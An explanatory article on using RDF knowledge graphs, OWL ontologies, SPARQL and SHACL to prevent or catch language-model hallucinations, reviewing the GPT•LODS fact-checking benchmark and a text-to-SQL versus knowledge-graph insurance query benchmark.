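# Grounding language models in ontologies and RDF knowledge graphs

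## Ontologies, RDF graphs and SPARQL, and how a language model can use them

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers a question by predicting a likely continuation. Its answers are fluent but sometimes false, and the wording rarely shows which ones are false. A knowledge graph stores information as separate statements about things and the relations between them, and a program can look up these statements one at a time. An ontology formally defines the classes and properties in a field and the rules that connect them. A medical ontology, for instance, might define drugs and diseases as classes and "treats" as a property that runs from a drug to a disease.

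Researchers use graphs and ontologies to keep a language model from giving false answers, or to catch those answers before anyone relies on them. They write the graph's statements in RDF, query them with SPARQL, and write ontologies in OWL, all of which are standards of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

### Why a language model produces fluent falsehoods

A "hallucination", or "fabricated answer", is a fluent statement that a model has made up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

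Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. Spelling has patterns, so models rarely misspell. Birthdays have none, since nothing about a name predicts a date. To make this precise, the paper compares writing a statement with an easier task, labelling a given statement as valid or erroneous. Any language model can do the labelling: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues then prove a lower bound:

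error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Both correction terms are small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated models. Labelling unseen birthdays as valid or erroneous is close to guesswork, so the model must make errors when it writes them, even if every sentence in the training text was true. Under this theory, if 20 percent of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong.

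Later training could teach the model to abstain when unsure, but the way researchers grade models discourages this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent confident.

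An explicit store avoids part of this problem. Yadav, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models*, explain that a model's knowledge is implicit in its parameters and retrieved through probabilistic generation, while a database is queried deterministically. A graph query therefore returns a birthday that occurs once in the graph as reliably as one that occurs a thousand times.

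RDF also lets a publisher group statements into a named graph and record the graph's publisher and licence, although W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) warns that RDF has no standard way to indicate that a graph's name represents its source. Rules in an ontology can expose statements that contradict each other. A query that matches nothing returns an empty result, which a program can report as "no answer found".

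Graphs contain mistakes and go out of date, so a fact retrieved from one may be false. A model may also guess when a query returns nothing. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search doesn't find an answer. The software around the model has to ensure that the missing result is reported.

These standards are older than today's language models. RDF dates from the late 1990s, and in 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, and colleagues described a "Semantic Web" whose content software agents could read, reason over and act on. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, trace a research boom from 2000 to 2010, after which the vision faded so much that it appears in none of the charts of AI history they collected. The languages are still used and maintained. Wikidata,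 the knowledge graph that complements Wikipedia, has an RDF form, and W3C's revision of the core standard, *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, became a Candidate Recommendation in April 2026.

### A graph of six triples

An RDF triple is one statement in the form subject, predicate, object. A set of triples makes a graph, because the subjects and objects act as nodes and each predicate acts as an arrow from one node to another. Here is a small invented graph about two people and two cities:

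```
ex:Mira     rdf:type        ex:Person .
ex:Mira     ex:birthplace   ex:Velmar .
ex:Tomas    ex:birthplace   ex:Velmar .
ex:Velmar   rdf:type        ex:City .
ex:Velmar   ex:country      ex:Norland .
ex:Osting   rdf:type        ex:City .
```

The predicate `rdf:type` means "is a", so Mira is a person and Velmar is a city. The graph has no `rdf:type` triple for Tomas.

Each name in the graph is an identifier, which the standards call a URI or IRI. The prefix `ex:` abbreviates a longer web-style address that belongs to the graph's publisher, so two publishers can each have a Velmar without confusion. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a survey by Aidan Hogan and colleagues, shows why names alone are ambiguous with the example of Santiago, which could be a city in Chile, Cuba or Spain, or an indie rock band. Many identifiers are deliberately opaque. Wikidata's identifier for the Chilean capital is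 Q2887, and its identifier for Eswatini stayed the same when the country changed its name from Swaziland. A separate triple attaches the readable name to the identifier as a label. Opaque identifiers suit language models less well than databases, because a model can easily produce a plausible Q-number that belongs to something else.

A database for triples is a triplestore, and the address at which it accepts queries is its endpoint. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Federated Query* even provides for a single query that merges data from several endpoints. The following SPARQL query asks which people have a birthplace in Norland:

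```
SELECT ?p WHERE {
  ?p  rdf:type       ex:Person .
  ?p  ex:birthplace  ?c .
  ?c  ex:country     ex:Norland .
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables. Running the query finds every way to fill them so that all three lines match triples in the graph. The line about persons matches only Mira, so `?p` is Mira. Mira's birthplace is Velmar, so `?c` is Velmar. The graph places Velmar in Norland, so the last line matches too, and the result is a single row containing Mira. Tomas has the same birthplace but is not in the result, because no triple identifies Tomas as a person.

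### Domain, range and disjointness

Three more triples turn the graph's vocabulary into a small ontology:

```
ex:birthplace   rdfs:domain        ex:Person .
ex:birthplace   rdfs:range         ex:City .
ex:Person       owl:disjointWith   ex:City .
```

A property's domain is the class its subjects belong to, and its range is the class its objects belong to. Two classes are disjoint if nothing belongs to both. Rules that state a domain, a range or disjointness are called axioms. Domain and range axioms come from RDF Schema, a small companion language to RDF, and disjointness axioms come from OWL, the Web Ontology Language. OWL also has other axioms, such as those that make a property symmetric or transitive or limit how many values it can take. *Knowledge Graphs* defines the domain axiom as an implication: if *x* has property *p*, and *p* has domain *c*, then *x* is of type *c*.

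What the axiom does to Tomas depends on how a program treats missing information. On the open-world reading, whatever the graph leaves out is simply unknown. Tomas has a birthplace, and only persons have birthplaces, so Tomas must be a person. A reasoner, which is a program that derives what follows logically from an ontology, adds the missing triple:

```
ex:Tomas   rdf:type   ex:Person .
```

Run the query again and it returns two rows, Mira and Tomas. The axiom has supplied a fact that nobody entered.

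On the closed-world reading, anything missing from the graph counts as false or as a violation. Given the same graph and axiom as before, a checking program finds that Tomas has a birthplace but finds no triple that makes Tomas a person, so it reports an error instead of adding a new fact. The query still returns only Mira.

W3C's *RDF 1.2 Schema* (2026) allows either reading and leaves the choice to the application. It notes that a data-checking tool might use domains and ranges to find errors, while a reasoning application might use them to infer additional information. OWL adopts the open-world reading. *Shape Expressions Schemas* (2015), which presents a language for checking the structure of RDF data, gives this as the reason conventional OWL tools are poorly suited to that task.

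SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is the standard language for closed-world constraints on RDF data. W3C adopted it in 2017 and is drafting a revision, *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026). A SHACL program takes a data graph and a set of constraints and reports every violation. In an example from *A Review of SHACL* (2021), the violation is an employee with no office number.

The result also depends on whether reasoning runs before checking. W3C allows a checker to work on a graph to which a reasoner has already added its conclusions. Tomas is then already a person when the check begins, so the violation disappears. A domain constraint checked after domain inference can never fail, because the inference adds the triple that the check requires.

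Suppose a language model outputs the statement "Velmar's birthplace is Norland". A closed-world check rejects it because the graph lists Velmar as a city and not as a person. An open-world reasoner with only the domain and range axioms accepts it and infers that Velmar is a person as well as a city, and that Norland is also a city. The reasoner finds a contradiction only if it also has the disjointness axiom. With an ontology that has few such axioms, a reasoner can therefore find few contradictions, however many classes the ontology defines.

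All three axioms miss a more ordinary error, such as "Mira's birthplace is Osting" when her birthplace is Velmar, because the triple still has a person as its subject and a city as its object. If an OWL axiom limited everyone to one birthplace, a reasoner with both triples would conclude that Velmar and Osting are the same city, because OWL allows one thing to have two names. It would find a contradiction only if the graph also stated that the two cities are different. A closed-world constraint of one birthplace per person would count two and report a violation.

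The two readings also affect what an empty result means. If a query for people born in Osting returns no rows, the answer is "nobody" when the graph is read as closed, but "unknown" when it is read as open. *Knowledge Graphs* describes a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats selected parts of a graph as complete. If the publisher had loaded Osting's entire birth register, "nobody" would be a fair conclusion. Without such a guarantee, a language model that rewrites an empty result as "nobody was born in Osting" has made something up.

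### Where a graph or an ontology can enter

Suppose a user asks where Mira was born, and the model on its own would answer "Osting". The graph could affect the answer at several points after the user asks the question.

The simplest way to use the graph is through the prompt. A program finds the triples about Mira and adds them to the question as text, a form of retrieval-augmented generation. Giving the model the right birthplace may prevent the error, but no later step compares the answer with the triples, so any error that does occur goes undetected. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes rely on whether a claim appeared in their training data rather than on the premise they were given. The program may also fetch triples about a different Mira. An ontology can be added to the prompt too, but the model can ignore its axioms.

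Alternatively, in text-to-SPARQL, the model writes a SPARQL query and the endpoint computes the answer. The result can then contain only birthplaces that are in the graph, and a missing fact produces an empty result. However, the model can write the wrong query. If it writes `ex:bornIn` where the graph has `ex:birthplace`, it gets zero rows and no error message, just as it would if the fact were missing. If it asks for Mira's country of birth when the user wanted the city, the endpoint returns true data that doesn't answer the user's question. The model can also introduce mistakes if it then puts the rows into prose.

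Before the query runs, a program can check it against the ontology. For example, a query for the birthplace of Velmar puts a city where the domain axiom requires a person, so the program can flag the mismatch and return the query to the model for repair. The program can also detect a property that the ontology does not contain. It cannot detect a well-formed query that answers the wrong question. If the user asks where Mira died and the model queries `ex:birthplace`, the query passes because its classes match the axioms. The program will also reject correct queries if the ontology gives a property too narrow a domain.

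A program can check a model's finished statement against the graph, however the model produced it. For example, the program turns the sentence "Mira was born in Osting" into a triple, looks up Mira's birthplace in the graph, finds Velmar and reports the disagreement. This can catch plausible, well-typed falsehoods that domain and range axioms miss, but only if the graph contains the relevant fact. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact leaves the statement unconfirmed, not refuted. The program can also mistranslate the sentence, since it has to determine which Mira the sentence is about and which property "was born in" corresponds to. Even when the program finds a mismatch, the statement may be true, for example if one source records a birthplace as a city and another as a district of that city.

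A reasoner can find errors that a lookup cannot. Suppose the model writes in one answer that Kestrel is a city and in another that Kestrel's birthplace is Velmar. The graph has no triple about Kestrel to check these answers against. But the two answers and the axioms together imply that Kestrel is both a person and a city, so the reasoner can report a contradiction without identifying which answer is wrong. It does not detect falsehoods that are consistent with each other and with the axioms, so it would not flag "Mira's birthplace is Osting" on its own. A reasoner can also derive answers from the graph's triples, as it did for Tomas.

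Yadav and colleagues divide the field into parametric methods, which change the model's weights through further training or direct editing, and non-parametric methods, which leave the weights alone. The non-parametric methods include constrained decoding, in which a program restricts the words that the model can output next, sometimes based on an ontology. This can limit the model to identifiers that exist, but it can't ensure that the model picks the right one.

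### How researchers classify these methods

Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference*, reviewed methods that use a graph while the model is answering. In December 2024 they searched three academic libraries, checked 103 results and selected nine papers for close analysis. They place these within two broader schemes. Pan and colleagues distinguish between graphs that improve language models, language models that improve graphs, and systems in which each supports the other. Agrawal and colleagues sort methods by whether the graph is used to train the model, produce the answer or validate it afterwards.

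Wagner and colleagues examine how the systems in the nine papers enter the graph, how they move through it, and what they finally give the model. For the question about Mira, entering the graph means finding the node `ex:Mira`. Most of the systems have a language model pick out the name and then look for that name in the graph; three of them also accept a node whose name is only similar in meaning. The systems differ more in how they move through the graph. Reasoning on Graphs has a model propose a path of relations in advance, such as birthplace and then country, and follows it from the starting node. Think-on-Graph has the model choose one relation at a time until it judges that it has enough information to answer. ChatTf, a system for questions about Chinese folklore, collects every triple around the entry node and ranks them.

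In the last step, eight of the nine systems put what they found into the prompt as text, and the ninth outputs the node it reached as the answer. One of the eight, by Ye and colleagues, also checks a finished answer. The model first responds unaided. The system then breaks the response into smaller questions and searches the graph for supporting paths to decide whether the answer is supported or needs correcting.

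Most of the reported gains are large. KnowledgeNavigator, which also moves step by step, reached 99.1 percent on questions that require two steps through a film graph, a relative improvement of 320 percent over the same model without the graph. But Think-on-Graph improved on its baseline by only 2 percent on Creak, a fact-checking test. Wagner and colleagues conclude that explicit knowledge from graphs makes hallucinations less likely.

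The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. Most of the benchmarks come with a designated knowledge base that usually contains the answer, which favors any method that searches it. The models tested were mostly GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, which are now several generations old, and a stronger model leaves less room for improvement. The most common scores also count only correct answers, so a fabricated answer and an "I don't know" both get zero. A system could therefore improve its score considerably without fabricating any less often on the questions it still fails. Outside the standard benchmarks, a system for answering questions about a car manual scored 34.3 percent. Its developers attributed its errors to complicated questions, similar information about different car models, and abbreviations specific to the field.

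The review also reports that systems that move through a graph step by step call the language model several times per question, which takes time and money. At a node in a large graph such as Wikidata, the model may have to choose among hundreds of relations without seeing where they lead.

Wagner and colleagues found that none of the graphs in these nine papers was based on a formal logic of the kind that underlies OWL, though some had classes and some restricted the use of certain relations. They recommend having models translate questions into SPARQL or a similar query language, making more use of the constraints in a graph's schema, and pairing language models with reasoners. The model would then handle the language, while the graph and the reasoner supply the knowledge.

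## Checking ChatGPT's statements against 400 RDF graphs

GPT•LODS searches RDF graphs after the model answers, whereas most of the systems that Wagner and colleagues reviewed search a graph beforehand. Michalis Mountantonakis and Yannis Tzitzikas built it in 2023 at the Greek research centre FORTH and the University of Crete. ChatGPT answers a question and then rewrites its answer as RDF triples. GPT•LODS looks for matching triples in published graphs and shows the user each match and the graph it came from.

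The first version, described in *Using Multiple RDF Knowledge Graphs for Enriching ChatGPT Responses* (2023), only added links. It recognised the names in an answer and connected them to entries in RDF graphs. ChatGPT was bad at providing such links on its own. When the two researchers asked it in March 2023 for RDF links about Aristotle, only one was correct, and the Wikidata identifier it gave belonged to something else.

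However, links do not show whether an answer is true. ChatGPT told Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas that Angelos Basinas had scored a penalty in the final of the 2004 European football championship. The linking service recognised "Greece" in that answer and found 87,000 facts about the country, none of which helped check the claim. A second, fact-checking service found the real scorer, Angelos Charisteas, in DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia content.

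### How LODsyndesis joins the graphs

Users of the checking service can search either DBpedia alone or LODsyndesis, which the same group made by combining 400 graphs, including DBpedia, Wikidata and the geographical database GeoNames. The 400 graphs together hold about 2 billion triples on 412 million things.

Joining the graphs is difficult because each publisher uses its own identifiers, so four graphs may have four identifiers for Aristotle and four for "birth place". Publishers can declare that two identifiers mean the same thing with the property `owl:sameAs`, and OWL has similar declarations for properties and classes. If one graph's Aristotle matches a second's, and the second's matches a third's, then the first and third also match, even if nobody has published that link. LODsyndesis works out such implied links in advance, starting from 45 million declared ones, and stores all the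 triples about a thing in one place. A search for Aristophanes' genre under DBpedia's property name therefore also finds the Wikidata triple, where the property is called P136.

LODsyndesis keeps conflicting values and records where each came from, but does not decide which graph is right. In an example that Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas gave in 2018, the joined graphs all give Stagira as Aristotle's birthplace but differ on the year of his birth.

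### From a sentence to a matching triple

Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas (2023), in *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity*, follow one answer through the service. A user asks where Odysseas Elytis, a Greek poet who won the Nobel Prize, was born. ChatGPT replies that it was Heraklion, in Crete. The service sends this sentence back to ChatGPT and asks for its facts as triples in DBpedia's format, in which the main one would look like this:

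```
dbr:Odysseas_Elytis   dbo:birthPlace   dbr:Heraklion .
```

The service first searches for exactly this triple (rule A). It sends DBpedia an ASK query, a kind of SPARQL query that returns only true or false:

```
ASK { dbr:Odysseas_Elytis  dbo:birthPlace  dbr:Heraklion }
```

If the result is true, the search ends and the user sees the matching triple. With LODsyndesis, an equivalent triple in another graph's vocabulary also counts as a match.

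If the result is false, the service looks for triples that share two of the three parts (rule B). One query keeps the subject and predicate and retrieves every birthplace the graph lists for Elytis, which would reveal a different city if the graph has one. Another keeps the subject and object and retrieves every property that connects Elytis to Heraklion, in case the graph records his birth there under a different property.

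If this also fails, the service collects every triple with Elytis as subject or object (rule C). A famous person can appear in a great many triples.

The service then ranks the candidates by how closely their wording resembles ChatGPT's triple. It strips the prefixes and underscores and splits words at capital letters, so that the triple above becomes "Odysseas Elytis birth Place Heraklion". It replaces opaque identifiers, such as Wikidata's, with their labels. A small language model trained to compare sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts each phrase into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The score for two vectors *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity:

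cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score of −1 means they point in opposite directions. The user sees the highest-scoring triples, usually one to five, with their scores and sources.

A triple in DBpedia confirmed that Elytis was born in Heraklion, though the researchers don't report which rule found it. *Real-Time Validation of ChatGPT facts using RDF Knowledge Graphs* (Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas, 2023) illustrates the later rules with an example about Salzburg. ChatGPT gave the wrong population, and rule B found the right figure under the same property. ChatGPT correctly named the mayor as Harald Preuner, but DBpedia stores his name as plain text under a different property, so only the similarity search in rule C found it.

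In each case the service returns triples and scores but does not label ChatGPT's statements true or false, so the user has to compare the triples with ChatGPT's answer.

### The benchmark of 2,000 facts

To test the method, Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT's free version at the time, for triples about famous Greek people, places in Greece, and events such as battles, earthquakes and elections. They chose Greek subjects because both are Greek and could check the facts more easily. In the summer of 2023 they searched the web for evidence on each of 2,000 facts. They labelled a fact correct if an online source supported it, and erroneous if they found a different answer or no evidence. By this standard, 1,461 facts (73 percent) were correct and 539 were erroneous.

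Most of the errors involved numbers and dates. All 74 of ChatGPT's statements about a person's nationality were correct, as were all 56 about what type of place something was. But it got none of the 19 areas right and only 3 of the 27 battle commanders.

The two researchers then ran every fact through the service and read up to three of the triples it returned. They counted a correct fact as confirmed if those triples supported it, and an incorrect fact as corrected if the triples contained the right answer.

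| | Facts | Correct in ChatGPT | Correct facts confirmed, DBpedia | Correct facts confirmed, LODsyndesis | Erroneous facts corrected, DBpedia | Erroneous facts corrected, LODsyndesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 1,000 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 92.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% |
| Places | 500 | 63.8% | 74.6% | 77.1% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| Events | 500 | 66.0% | 75.1% | 76.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| All | 2,000 | 73.1% | 79.1% | 85.3% | 55.4% | 58.0% |

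The other 399 graphs added less than one might expect from their number. LODsyndesis confirmed 90 more correct facts and corrected 14 more erroneous ones than DBpedia alone, and 88 of these 104 facts were about people. Wikidata, YAGO and Freebase, three other general-purpose graphs, cover people well, but few of the 400 added much about Greek lakes or battles. A specialised graph can still help with a particular question. For instance, DBpedia does not list the native countries of the mahi-mahi, but the service found them through LODsyndesis in FishBase, a database of fish. Searching LODsyndesis took 7.9 seconds per fact on average, compared with 3.5 for DBpedia.

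### How much a match proves

The researchers read three triples per fact because the top one was often true but didn't help check ChatGPT's claim. For example, ChatGPT gave Thessaloniki as one person's birthplace. The top triple from DBpedia gave Greece, which is compatible with Thessaloniki. Only the second triple, which gave the city of Larissa, showed that ChatGPT was wrong.

So the 85.3 and 58.0 percent measure how often a knowledgeable person could find the answer in a short list. They don't give the service's catch rate, the share of wrong answers that a check flags, because the service flags nothing. The published counts do allow a rough estimate of what a program could conclude without a person. This is how the 2,000 facts divide by the kind of match found in LODsyndesis (the published table has a misprint in the second row, corrected here from its totals):

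| Match found | Correct facts | Erroneous facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same or equivalent triple | 571 | 0 |
| Same subject and predicate | 251 | 273 |
| Same subject and object | 241 | 16 |
| Only similar triples about the subject | 398 | 250 |

A program that accepted only facts in the first row would approve 39 percent of the correct facts and none of the erroneous ones. If it also flagged facts for which the graph had the same subject and predicate but a different object, it would catch 51 percent of the errors and flag 17 percent of the correct facts. Nearly half of its flags would be mistaken. For example, it would flag ChatGPT's statement that Georgios Papanikolaou, who developed a test for cervical cancer, was known for the "Pap test", because the graph has an identifier for "Pap Smear" instead.

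The similarity score would not fix this, since it measures only how closely ChatGPT's fact resembles the one in the graph. ChatGPT gave Papanikolaou's birth date as 13 May 1886, but the graph has 13 May 1883. Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas note that wrong numbers and dates like this can score very high against the right ones. A program that took a high score as confirmation would accept many of ChatGPT's most common errors.

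Even the perfect result in the first row calls for some caution, because the labels and the check are not independent. The researchers accepted DBpedia and Wikidata as evidence when they labelled the facts. ChatGPT's training data also included Wikipedia, where DBpedia gets its content. An error in a Wikipedia article could therefore appear in both ChatGPT's statement and DBpedia, and the check would count the exact match as confirmation.

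DBpedia contains bad triples. Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026), in *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, checked about 600,000 of them against the domains and ranges in DBpedia's own ontology. Between 15 and 18 percent violated these constraints, depending on the sample. For example, one triple gives the occupation of the physician Ibn al-Tilmidh as Baghdad. These percentages don't measure how many triples are false, because some of the ontology's definitions are too narrow. DBpedia's property for an academic discipline expects an academic journal as its subject, so the true statement that Einstein's discipline was physics counts as a violation. The check also misses false triples whose subjects and objects have the right types.

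A missing triple proves even less than a match. The service returned no useful answer for 441 facts, of which 215 (49 percent) were correct, compared with 73 percent of all the facts. An unconfirmed fact is therefore more doubtful than an average one but, in line with the open-world reading, far from refuted. Sometimes the graph contained the answer inside a long passage of text, or under one of several similar property names such as "population" and "populationTotal". Some false claims are also hard to refute from a graph. ChatGPT said that the politician Charilaos Florakis had a child named Artemis. Florakis had no children, so LODsyndesis has no triple about them that could contradict the claim, and the closest match it returned was his surname.

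Adding graphs also introduces more contradictions. When the top triples gave conflicting values for a fact, such as a town's population, the researchers counted it as unconfirmed or uncorrected. Outdated data makes this worse, because populations and mayors change. LODsyndesis had 400 datasets and 2 billion triples in 2018, and its developers gave the same figures in 2024, which suggests that the index had not grown and may not have kept up with its sources. DBpedia's own endpoint is the safer choice for recent facts.

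The remaining weakness is that ChatGPT, which may have made the original mistake, also writes the triples used in the search. It often chose identifiers badly even when its facts were right, sometimes pointing to a disambiguation page instead of a person or place. Of the 334 different properties it used in the benchmark, only 190 exist in DBpedia, and for events only 35 percent do. Rule C exists largely to handle these errors.

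An error in translating a sentence into a triple would be more serious. If ChatGPT told the user that Elytis was born in Athens but wrote Heraklion in the triple, the service would confirm a statement that the user never saw. The benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens, because the researchers asked ChatGPT for triples directly instead of having it convert prose into triples. The service also doesn't check whether the triples in an answer are logically consistent with each other, which would require a reasoner.

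### Since 2023

The scores above describe GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023, and the developers have not published a comparable test with a newer model. *Combining LLMs and Hundreds of Knowledge Graphs for Data Enrichment* (Mountantonakis, Koumakis and Tzitzikas, November 2024) presents an extended version, GPToLODS+. Users can hold a dialogue with it, and other programs can call it. It can also use separate tools to recognise the names in an answer and give ChatGPT the right identifiers before ChatGPT writes the triples. This should reduce bad identifiers, but ChatGPT can still misstate the relation between two things. The new version still used GPT-3.5 and the same three rules. In one example ChatGPT said the Acropolis Museum exhibits approximately 4,000 objects, and the service found a triple that gave "4,250+". The user again has to decide whether that confirms or corrects the answer.

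Other researchers use a program, rather than the model, to find the identifiers. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes a check of 76 facts written by GPT-4.1 about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. The program looks up each name with Wikidata's search tool, then uses SPARQL to test whether the stated relation holds between the two things.

*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which a language model gives the verdict that GPT•LODS leaves to the user. The program identifies the things a sentence mentions and retrieves every DBpedia triple about them. A ranking model keeps the five most relevant triples, and GPT-4o mini uses them to label the sentence supported, refuted or unresolved. If the sentence is unresolved, the program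 searches the web and tries again, which happened for about 23 percent of claims in one configuration.

The test used 1,000 claims from FEVER, a standard collection of human-written statements. With DBpedia alone, the program's precision was 0.944, so its verdicts were usually right, but its recall was only 0.734 because it often couldn't reach a verdict. Using DBpedia first and the web second raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to 0.917, and a stronger model raised it to 0.931. But GPT-4o mini scored 0.909 with the web alone and 0.801 with no evidence. In this test the graph added little accuracy to a web search, though it settled most claims with short, readable evidence.

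These scores leave out every claim that FEVER labels as having too little evidence. When Kolli and colleagues included those claims, accuracy fell from 93.1 to 70.2 percent. Some of the labels are questionable. The program had found evidence for 150 such claims, and for more than 70 percent of them, at least one of two human annotators considered the evidence sufficient. But the researchers acknowledge that their program has no proper way to report that evidence is missing, and that a small mistake in identifying a name can lead to a wrong verdict.

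Language models can also check the facts in a knowledge graph, which is useful because experts cannot check millions of triples by hand. Shami et al. (2026) built FactCheck, a benchmark that tests how well models do this.

Newer models still write unsupported triples. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models in September and October 2026 to write down everything they knew about 500 randomly chosen subjects, as triples. Another language model compared a sample of the triples with Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject, and it could answer that these texts didn't settle whether a triple was true. The texts supported 67.1 percent of the sampled triples from GPT-5.4, the model with the best overall score. This figure is not comparable with the 73 percent for GPT-3.5 on famous Greek subjects, because the remaining triples are not necessarily false and the judging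 model agreed with human raters only 83 percent of the time.

In a separate test of nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Giordano and Razniewski found that the F1 score rose from 0.192 to 0.507. Scores differed mainly because the models covered different amounts of the reference material. Precision stayed between 60 and 86 percent.

They also asked three models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", and told the models to return an empty list for anything they didn't know. GPT-5.4 wrote 213 triples about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 1,944 about 43. Looking these things up in a graph would not show that they were invented, because a search for an imaginary strait returns the same empty result as a search for a real one that the graph omits.

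## An insurance database queried through a knowledge graph and through SQL

GPT•LODS checks facts that a model has already stated from memory. A company's private records are not in the model's memory, so the model has to write a database query to answer questions about them. Companies usually keep such records in relational databases, which store data in tables and are queried in SQL. As in text-to-SPARQL, the model can write a query that runs without an error but computes the wrong thing.

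Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), of data.world, a company that sells knowledge graph software, tested whether a model makes fewer mistakes when it queries an insurance database through a knowledge graph instead of in SQL. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, they reported that GPT-4 answered 16.7 percent of the questions correctly in SQL and 54.2 percent through the graph. The cause of this large gap is harder to identify because GPT-4 had different information in the two conditions.

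### The tables, the ontology and the questions

The tables come from a data model for property and casualty insurance published by the Object Management Group, a standards body. The benchmark uses 13 of the model's 199 tables, which cover policies, premiums, claims, catastrophes and the roles that people play in an insurance agreement. The researchers entered a couple of rows in each table by hand.

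The researchers wrote 43 questions and sorted them in two ways. The first is whether a question only retrieves records, such as a list of claims with their opening and closing dates, or needs a calculation, such as the average time to settle a claim. The second is whether it needs more than four tables.

To turn the database into a knowledge graph, Sequeda and colleagues wrote an OWL ontology with 11 classes, such as policy, claim and agent, and specified a domain and a range for each property that connects two classes. They also wrote a mapping in R2RML, W3C's language for describing how rows in a table correspond to triples. The data stay in the tables, and data.world's software uses the mapping to translate each SPARQL query into SQL. Both routes therefore end with a SQL query over the same rows, but GPT-4 writes that query in the SQL route, while the software writes it in the knowledge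 graph route.

GPT-4 got one short prompt per question, with no worked examples. In the SQL condition, the prompt listed the 13 tables' names, columns, data types and foreign keys, which are declared links from one table to another. In the graph condition, it contained the ontology. Neither prompt included the mapping or the data.

The researchers ran each query and compared its result with that of a reference query written by a human expert. They ignored column names and the order of rows and columns, but a query failed if it left out a column, had a syntax error or ran for more than 60 seconds. GPT-4's output varies, so they repeated the questions over about three weeks and scored each question by the share of runs that succeeded. The table shows the average scores.

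| Type of question | Questions | SQL | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, up to four tables | 12 | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Calculation, up to four tables | 11 | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Retrieval, more than four tables | 10 | 0% | 35.7% |
| Calculation, more than four tables | 10 | 0% | 38.5% |
| All | 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |

GPT-4 failed in SQL because of the number of tables, and evidently not because of the arithmetic. It did better on the calculations than on plain retrieval, although two of the calculations only require counting policies or claims.

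GPT-4 also made different kinds of mistakes in the two languages. In SQL, it invented column names, filtered on values the database doesn't contain, and joined tables in ways the database doesn't support. In SPARQL, it skipped a step in a chain of properties or followed a property in the wrong direction, but the researchers found no invented class or property. They could not explain this, because both prompts had the same structure and they had seen ChatGPT invent SPARQL properties elsewhere. Some answers in both languages were nearly right. When asked for claim numbers, GPT-4 sometimes returned the database's internal identifier for each claim instead, which counted as a failure.

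The scores could also be too high. With only a couple of rows per table, a faulty query can return the right answer by chance. Sequeda and colleagues suggest testing with other data to find such cases.

### One question in both forms

One of the questions asks for every policy, by policy number, and the ID of the agent who sold it. The answer is in these two tables, shown here without most of their columns:

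```
Policy                ( Policy_Identifier, Policy_Number, ... )
Agreement_Party_Role  ( Agreement_Identifier, Party_Identifier,
                        Party_Role_Code, ... )
```

No table or column in the schema has the word "agent" in its name. The data model treats a policy as a kind of agreement, and an agent as a party with a particular role in that agreement. A correct SQL query looks like this:

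```
SELECT p.Policy_Number, r.Party_Identifier
FROM   Policy p
JOIN   Agreement_Party_Role r
       ON r.Agreement_Identifier = p.Policy_Identifier
WHERE  r.Party_Role_Code = 'AG'
```

The `JOIN` combines rows from the two tables when the columns after `ON` match. Those columns have different names, and the definitions connect them only through a third table, Agreement, which is not among the 13. A capable model could still work this out, but it has no way to infer the last line, because the code `'AG'` for agents is in the data and the table definition gives only the column's type, text of up to 20 characters. If GPT-4 guesses `'AGENT'`, the query returns no rows. If it leaves the line out, the query also returns policy holders, who are in the same table under the code `'PH'`.

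The ontology, by contrast, has a property for exactly this relation:

```
in:soldByAgent   rdfs:domain   in:Policy .
in:soldByAgent   rdfs:range    in:Agent .
```

Apart from a wrapper that sends it to data.world's software, the SPARQL query needs three lines:

```
SELECT ?number ?id WHERE {
  ?policy  in:policyNumber  ?number .
  ?policy  in:soldByAgent   ?agent .
  ?agent   in:agentId       ?id .
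}
```

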